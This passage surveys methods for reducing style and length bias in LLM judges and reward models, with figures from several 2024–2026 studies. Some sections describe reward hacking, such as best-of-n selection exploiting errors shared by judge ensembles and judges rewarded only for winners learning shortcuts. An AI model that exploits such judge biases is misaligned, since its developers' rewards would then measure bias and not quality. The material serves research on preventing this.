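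Later work tested whether reward models have such a scale. *WildReward* (2026) found that conventional reward models are poor at scoring answers to different prompts on one scale, and trained a model to predict ordered grades that mean the same for every prompt, using grades derived from users' reactions in real conversations. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled answers to many prompts, kept the 30% with the highest scores and checked their human ratings. On HelpSteer, a dataset with ratings from 0 to 4, the answers selected by six ordinary reward models averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting each prompt's average score, which doesn't change any choice between answers to the same prompt, lowered each model's result by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The scores therefore contained useful information about differences between prompts, although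 Bradley–Terry training doesn't require it.

Training can add more of this information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on groups of four rated answers, with and without a term that matched each prompt's average score to its average rating. With the larger of their two models, the term raised the average rating of answers selected across prompts by 0.118 points, but slightly lowered accuracy on same-prompt comparisons, from 76.1% to 75.3%.

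How much pooling prompts widens the quality spread depends on the data. Differences between prompts account for 26% of the variance in HelpSteer's validation ratings, so pooling makes the spread only about 16% wider. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because a single person rated each answer and that person's inconsistency adds to the variance within prompts. In HelpSteer's successor, HelpSteer2, differences between prompts account for almost none of the variance.

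Comparing answers across prompts can improve a judge or a filtered dataset, but it doesn't help a policy choose among its own samples for a prompt. Those samples would all be compared with the same outside answers, which shifts their scores by the same amount on average and leaves the expected update unchanged. In a filtered dataset, pooling answers across prompts also favors prompts that the model already answers well. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score, 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 selected answers came from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers.

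### Making the answers alike in style

A developer can shrink σ_b directly by having a language model rewrite all the answers in one style before the judge sees them. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) gives a procedure for short factual answers. A model first writes its own answer to the question, and a second prompt inserts each of the two answers into that text, so that the results differ only in the answer. This works because a short factual answer is easy to separate from its wording. In a long essay or an explanation, the wording is part of the quality, and a rewrite could repair a mistake or introduce one.

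Rewriting also doesn't fix errors caused by something other than style. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student solutions to mathematics problems that a judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format without changing their logic. The judge still misgraded 64 of them by at least two points. The researchers had chosen these cases for their large errors, so style may matter more in ordinary ones, but here the judge mainly had trouble following the students' reasoning.

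Another approach leaves the answers unchanged and limits how much any one feature can contribute to the reward. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that compares answers along three learned dimensions, which roughly contrast helpfulness with verbosity, accuracy with fluency, and safety with directness. The training algorithm scales each dimension separately, as GRPO does with a single score, and adds up the results with weights that depend on the prompt. If one dimension accounts for too much of the variance during training, the algorithm lowers its weight.

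Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this method reached a length-corrected win rate of 56.5% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended requests. GRPO with an ordinary reward model of the same size reached 41.9%. The new method's answers were also 15% shorter on average than GRPO's.

Scaling each dimension separately can increase the effect of bias in groups where bias varies less than quality. Suppose one dimension measured only quality and another only bias, with equal weights. Scaling would give both the same spread in every group. That would cut the flip rate from 35% to 25% in a group where bias varied twice as much as quality, but raise it from 6% to 25% in a group where bias varied only a fifth as much as quality. The method therefore relies on weights that favor quality.

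### Training judges to separate material from immaterial differences

A judge can also learn to disregard style. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters to compare answers in four steps. The judge lists the differences between two answers and marks each as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria, rates both answers on each criterion, and picks a winner. Length and decorative formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them.

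A much larger model wrote the training examples. It saw the list of differences but not the answers when it wrote the criteria, which made it harder to invent criteria to support a choice it had already made. Reinforcement learning then refined the judge on comparisons of moderate difficulty, which the judge had got right in two to six of eight attempts. The judge received a reward only if it named the right winner, and the reward grew with the share of a reference list of material differences that it had found. Each claim could match only one item on the list, and claims beyond the length of the list didn't count, so the judge couldn't increase its reward by padding its claims.

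The table shows the 8-billion-parameter judge at three points. The last column gives verdicts in which the judge picked the right winner without relying on the reference differences.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right for the wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Then rewards for the right winner only | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
| Then the full RightDiff reward | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

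Rewarding the judge only for picking the right winner taught it to rely on shortcuts, which hurt its results on RM-Bench, a benchmark that sets style against correctness. However, one language model produced the reference differences and another did the matching, so the last column measures agreement with a strong model's reasons, which may be biased too.

Chen and colleagues also used the judge to label preference pairs for DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 33.5% to 47.1%, but the length-corrected rate rose only from 36.2% to 42.5%, so some of the improvement probably came from longer answers. With Skywork, an ordinary reward model, the corrected rate reached 41.5%, so the new judge's advantage over it was small in this test.

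RightDiff's main drawback is that it is slow, because the judge writes out its whole analysis for each comparison. It also always names a winner, even when every difference it finds is immaterial and the sensible verdict is a tie. Something else must then decide the choice, possibly answer length.

### Averaging over runs and over judges

Averaging repeated verdicts from the same judge reduces noise but not bias. If the judge scores an answer k times, the average is q + b plus the average of k noise terms. The noise variance shrinks to σ_ε²/k, while q and b are the same on every run. In the example with σ_q at 0.1 and σ_b at 0.2, a judge whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 picks the worse answer in 39% of pairs. Averaging four runs lowers that to 37%, and no number of runs can bring it below 35%.

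Averaging over different judges can do better, because some of their biases may cancel. If J judges have the same bias spread σ_b and their biases have an average correlation of ρ, the spread of the average bias is

σ_b · √((1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J)

With ρ at 0.5, averaging five judges without noise reduces σ_b from 0.2 to 0.155 and the flip rate from 35% to 32%. Averaging a thousand would reduce the flip rate only to 30%, while halving σ_b would reduce it to 25%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that, after averaging, best-of-n selection can still exploit exactly the part of the error that all the judges share.

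Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If all five judges add 0.2 points for a closing summary, their scores look just as they would if summaries really made answers 0.2 points better. Disagreement between judges doesn't help, because it reflects only the errors they don't share. Detecting shared errors takes an outside standard, such as an answer checker. If that standard is a stronger judge, its own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel. They recommend using two standards whose errors are unrelated, so that the mistakes of each drop out of the covariance.

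### Dropping close pairs and weighting pairs by their gap

Other methods keep the judge's scores but drop or down-weight the gaps that seem least reliable. *AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) adds a second training signal to GRPO. It pairs each answer in a group of eight with every lower-scoring one, drops the pairs whose rewards differ by less than a set margin, and applies a DPO-style loss to the rest.

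Their reward combined correctness, format and how well the model's stated confidence matched its success. Under that reward, two correct answers with stated confidences of 90% and 95% differ by 0.0075 points, which a reasonable margin would filter out. However, the ordinary GRPO signal remains, and because it is divided by the standard deviation, such a gap still produces a full-sized update when the answers are otherwise tied.

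After training on grade-school mathematics, three small models scored within 0.2 points of their plain GRPO results on the same kind of problem. On six other mathematics benchmarks, they gained 0.2 to 5.6 points on single attempts. The comparison adds the whole second signal at once, so the margin's contribution is unclear.

The opposite choice is to keep every pair and give more weight to those with wider score gaps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF*, multiply each pair's DPO loss by the score difference raised to a power between 0 and 1. They tested this on Alpaca-7B with a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. On a reward model not used for the weighting, ordinary DPO raised the average score from −1.068 to −1.010, and the weighted version raised it to −0.961. If both reward models shared a bias, this measure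 would have counted learning that bias as an improvement.

The table shows the calculated effect of both methods on the earlier mixture of wide prompts (σ_q of 1.0) and narrow ones (0.1), with σ_b at 0.2. It gives how much bias a policy gains for each point of quality when it learns from preference pairs.

| Treatment of the pairs | Half the prompts narrow | 90% narrow | All narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
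| Every pair counts equally | 0.21 | 1.19 | 4.00 |
| Drop pairs with a gap below 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 4.00 |
| Weight each pair by its gap | 0.08 | 0.37 | 4.00 |

Both methods help when the prompts are mixed, because wide gaps come mostly from prompts where the answers really differ in quality. Weighting by the gap gives the same figures as policy-gradient training without GRPO's division. (The developers of *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) left out that division when they trained a judge with GRPO, because in 78% of groups all the sampled verdicts chose the same answer and only small differences in calibration remained.)

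If every prompt is narrow, neither method changes the share of the gap that comes from quality. On average, a wide gap on a narrow prompt is 20% quality and 80% bias, the same as a small gap. Dropping the close pairs lowers the flip rate among the rest from 35% to 16%, but the winners' lead over the losers is still four times as large in bias as in quality. Only 11% of the pairs are left, so the developer has to generate and judge nine times as many pairs as the policy learns from.

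These methods also need a judge whose score gaps reflect differences in quality. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) found in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* that reward models' score gaps clustered near zero, whereas GPT-4 spread its ratings of the same kind of pairs fairly evenly from "negligibly better" to "distinctly superior". Training a reward model to keep a wider gap where GPT-4 rated the difference as larger raised its accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7% on the dataset's test pairs.

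GPT-4's ratings are expensive, so they also proposed a cheaper version that widens any below-average gap toward the average for its batch. This could do harm on close pairs, because if length decided the label, the reward model would learn to prefer length more strongly. Several DPO variants are more cautious with such pairs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes one that starts with the clearest pairs and adds closer ones later.

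### Discounting answers whose status could flip

In group-based reinforcement learning, a small error in the scores matters most when it moves an answer from one side of the group's average to the other, because training then makes a bad answer more probable or a good answer less probable. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give less weight to answers that an error could easily move across the average.

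A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called features, and its last layer multiplies them by a list of weights to get the score. For each answer, the method calculates the smallest change in those weights that would move the answer to the other side of the average:

radius = |advantage| / distance of the answer's features from the group's average

The algorithm then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/radius, where ε is a cutoff. With ε at 0.05 and a feature distance of 1, an answer 0.5 points above average counts as 0.45 above, but an answer only 0.02 points above average counts as 0.03 below. The method therefore reverses the update for the most fragile answers instead of ignoring them. In the main experiment with the smallest policy, these answers made up 40% of each batch.

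Ono and colleagues compared the method with GRPO without the division. With a stronger judge that was not used in training, they measured how often the policy's answers beat human-written ones.

| Task and policy | Before training | GRPO without division | With discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
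| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

The gains were largest with the smallest policy and, in a separate test, with the least preference data for the reward model. The extra calculation took almost no time. However, Ono and colleagues used the same strong judge to tune the settings of every method, which may make all the results look better than they are. When the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was very weak, quality fell sharply with or without the discounting.

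The formula also limits which errors the method can catch. The score is a weighted sum of the features, so an answer's advantage is its feature difference multiplied by the weights. Dividing by the distance cancels the size of that difference and leaves only how closely its direction matches the weights. A small gap can therefore still have a large radius. If a reward model strongly favors length and one answer differs from the rest of its group only in being slightly longer, its radius is large and it keeps most of its advantage.
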